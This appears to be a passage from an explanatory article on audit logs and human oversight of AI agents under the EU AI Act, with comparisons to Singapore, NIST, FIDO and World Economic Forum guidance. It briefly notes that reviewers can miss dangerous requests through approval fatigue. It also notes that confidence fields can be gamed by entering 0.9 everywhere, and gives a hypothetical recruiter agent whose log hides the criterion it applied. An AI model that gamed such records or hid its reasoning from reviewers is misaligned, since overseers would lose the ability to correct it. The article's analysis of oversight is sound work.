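The European Union's AI Act applies its logging and oversight duties to *high-risk* systems, such as those that filter job applications, score people for credit or decide who receives public benefits. The Act doesn't mention agents by name, so whether the duties apply to an agent depends on its use. An agent that deletes old backups or edits code doesn't normally have one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* goes too far when it tells developers that their agent is "probably high-risk".

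An agent that reads 300 job applications for a company and rejects 240 would normally be high-risk under the Act. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system (or has it developed) and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
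| 13 | Provider | Deployers can interpret the output, and instructions explain the system's accuracy, its limits, its oversight measures and how to read the logs |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

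### Recording an event and understanding it

Article 12 of the Act requires logs that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, follow its performance after sale, and monitor its operation. The provider chooses the format and almost all the fields. The Act specifies fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Even these logs don't have to include a goal, reason or confidence figure.

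Article 14 is harder to comply with, because it requires that the people in charge be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

The recruitment agent could meet the first duty but fail the second. Its log might show that it opened application 112 at 14:05, scored it 41 and rejected it, but not that it treated three years of parental leave as a lack of experience. If the agent also reported its interpretation, such as "experience means years in paid work up to today", the recruiter could correct it. An action report is therefore one way to support the oversight that Article 14 requires, but a provider can choose another.

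Article 13 doesn't fill the gap either, because the instructions it requires describe the system as a whole. They might include the agent's rate of agreement with experienced recruiters, such as 90%. That figure is a useful record of past performance, but the recruiter can't tell from it which of the 240 rejections to examine.

The word "effectively" in Article 14 could become important, because a company might log every approval and provide a stop button but still have reviewers who notice as few dangerous requests as Anthropic's testers did. Courts and regulators will have to decide whether that is effective oversight.

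The Help Net Security article recommends signing each log entry with a key that the agent doesn't hold, to expose later changes. Its author is developing a tool that does this. The article acknowledges that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs. Signatures would make the recruitment agent's log stronger evidence, but they wouldn't explain the score of 41.

Six months may also be too short. If a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the company could have lawfully deleted the log already, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

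### Dates and unfinished standards

The duties for the listed uses, including recruitment, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then amended the Act. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. Articles that give August 2026 as the deadline, including Help Net Security's, are out of date on this point.

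Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Two draft standards could give developers more detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the logging of AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 covers logging and human oversight under European rules. Neither was finished in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. The European standard could have more legal weight, because a provider that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Both would still be voluntary. The delay gives the drafters 16 more months, but developers also need time to build what the standards specify.

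### What national and industry guidance asks for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to define the checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. Permanent deletion would be a sensible checkpoint in the file-server case, but a company still has to decide what to show the person approving it.

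In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working mainly on agents' identity, security and ability to work together. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises support for industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. It also promises guidelines, but doesn't specify what a record of an agent's actions should contain.

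NIST also asked for comments on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority, and received about 650 responses by email. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or start afresh, though more favoured adapting them. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said it would begin with basic requirements for identifying agents, telling them apart from people and establishing who delegated authority to them. He also warned against exhausting people with requests for consent, which is the same danger as approval fatigue.

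Payments may get a detailed standard sooner. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for passkeys, is developing specifications for agents that buy things. Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance to start work on interoperable standards for agentic commerce* reports that they would let a user give an agent verifiable instructions and let a shop check that the agent is acting within them. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, so card networks could eventually require the specifications by contract even if no law does.

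The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes a record for each deployment of an agent. It would list the agent's scope, authority, controls and accountable owners, the evidence required, and when to renew the authorisation. Naming owners would partly answer Ihsanullah's question about who remains responsible. But one record would cover thousands of actions, so it would be more like a job description than an account of work done. The Forum calls the proposal an early contribution to standardisation and expects to revise it.

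| Source | What people should record or see | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Event logs, instructions, and whatever people need for effective oversight | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply |
| Singapore's framework | Limits on the agent and points at which a person must approve | No |
| NIST's work on identity | Who the agent is and who gave it authority | No |
| FIDO Alliance | The user's instructions and proof that a purchase stays within them | No, unless a contract requires it |
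| World Economic Forum | The scope, authority, controls and owners of each deployment | No |

As described here, none of the voluntary efforts calls for agents to report how sure they are about individual actions. These efforts focus on identity and authority, perhaps because companies already manage both for employees and ordinary software.

### The case for agreeing on a format now

The best argument for a shared format is that some tasks cross organisations. At the Vienna session, Brian Trammell noted that companies already attach a trace identifier to requests between their own services, but that this works only in closed environments. The company with the full file server can use any format, because its own runtime writes the records and its staff read them. The traveller with the wrong ticket depends on records from three organisations. If one of them labels the limit "cabin" and another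 writes it in a sentence, an auditor's software may not detect that the limit disappeared.

A common format would also save work. Suhas Nandakumar told the session that dozens of agent frameworks each communicate in their own way, so developers keep writing custom connections between them. Linking every pair of 12 incompatible frameworks would take 66 connections (12 × 11 / 2), while a shared format would take only 12 converters, one for each framework.

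Buyers would also benefit from a standard that required all suppliers to attach their agents' confidence figures to the same kind of statement. Buyers could then compare the figures and check them against results.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Nobody can add trace identifiers to past records, and companies that build private formats before the EU's deadline may resist replacing them later.

### The case for waiting

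Farrell argued in Vienna that the authorisation information agents would have to pass on is very complicated, and that nobody has shown it can be handled safely. He suggested letting others produce a working example first and then filling the gaps. Grace Rachmany wrote in the chat that what looks like fragmentation could also be early experimentation.

This argument is strongest for the fields that an agent declares. The experiments on confidence measured whether agents' figures were accurate, but not whether reviewers of office or coding work catch more mistakes after reading them. Harm scope has even less evidence behind it. A standard that required both fields could lock in the wrong definitions for years, because formats can be slow to change. For example, developers had identified several gaps in the Model Context Protocol's risk hints but had not filled them by late 2026.

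Suppliers can also fill in required fields without telling reviewers anything useful. If an auditor checks only that every record contains a confidence figure, a supplier can get its certificate by entering 0.9 each time.

Different industries need different information. A bank needs the payee, the amount and whether it can recall the payment. A recruiter needs to know which criterion led to a rejection, and whether it disadvantages some applicants. A single "harm" field with values from 1 to 5 could be used in both records, but it wouldn't give the bank or the recruiter these details.

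The standard may also go unused. Santosh Pallagatti asked why the communities behind existing agent protocols, which already manage sessions and context at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF layer. Eliot Lear recalled an earlier IETF framework that, arguably, nobody deployed.

### A small standard first

These arguments apply to different parts of the record, so standards bodies can standardize some parts without standardizing all of them. Artur Hecker suggested in Vienna that the group should perhaps attempt at most some descriptive information and pointers to blocks of content that the protocol doesn't interpret. Trammell similarly asked for the smallest set of building blocks that would make the new kinds of interaction work.

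A small standard for action records could cover the trace identifier, the time, the responsible owner, the instruction as given, the limits passed on with each delegation, and a mark showing whether each entry was declared or derived. Organisations need these fields to follow a task from one organisation to the next, and software can supply or check most of them. Each industry could define a separate block for the agent's confidence, doubts and description of harm. A standards body would have good reason to add one of those fields to the standard later if reviewers in that industry stopped more harmful actions when they had it, without refusing many more harmless ones.
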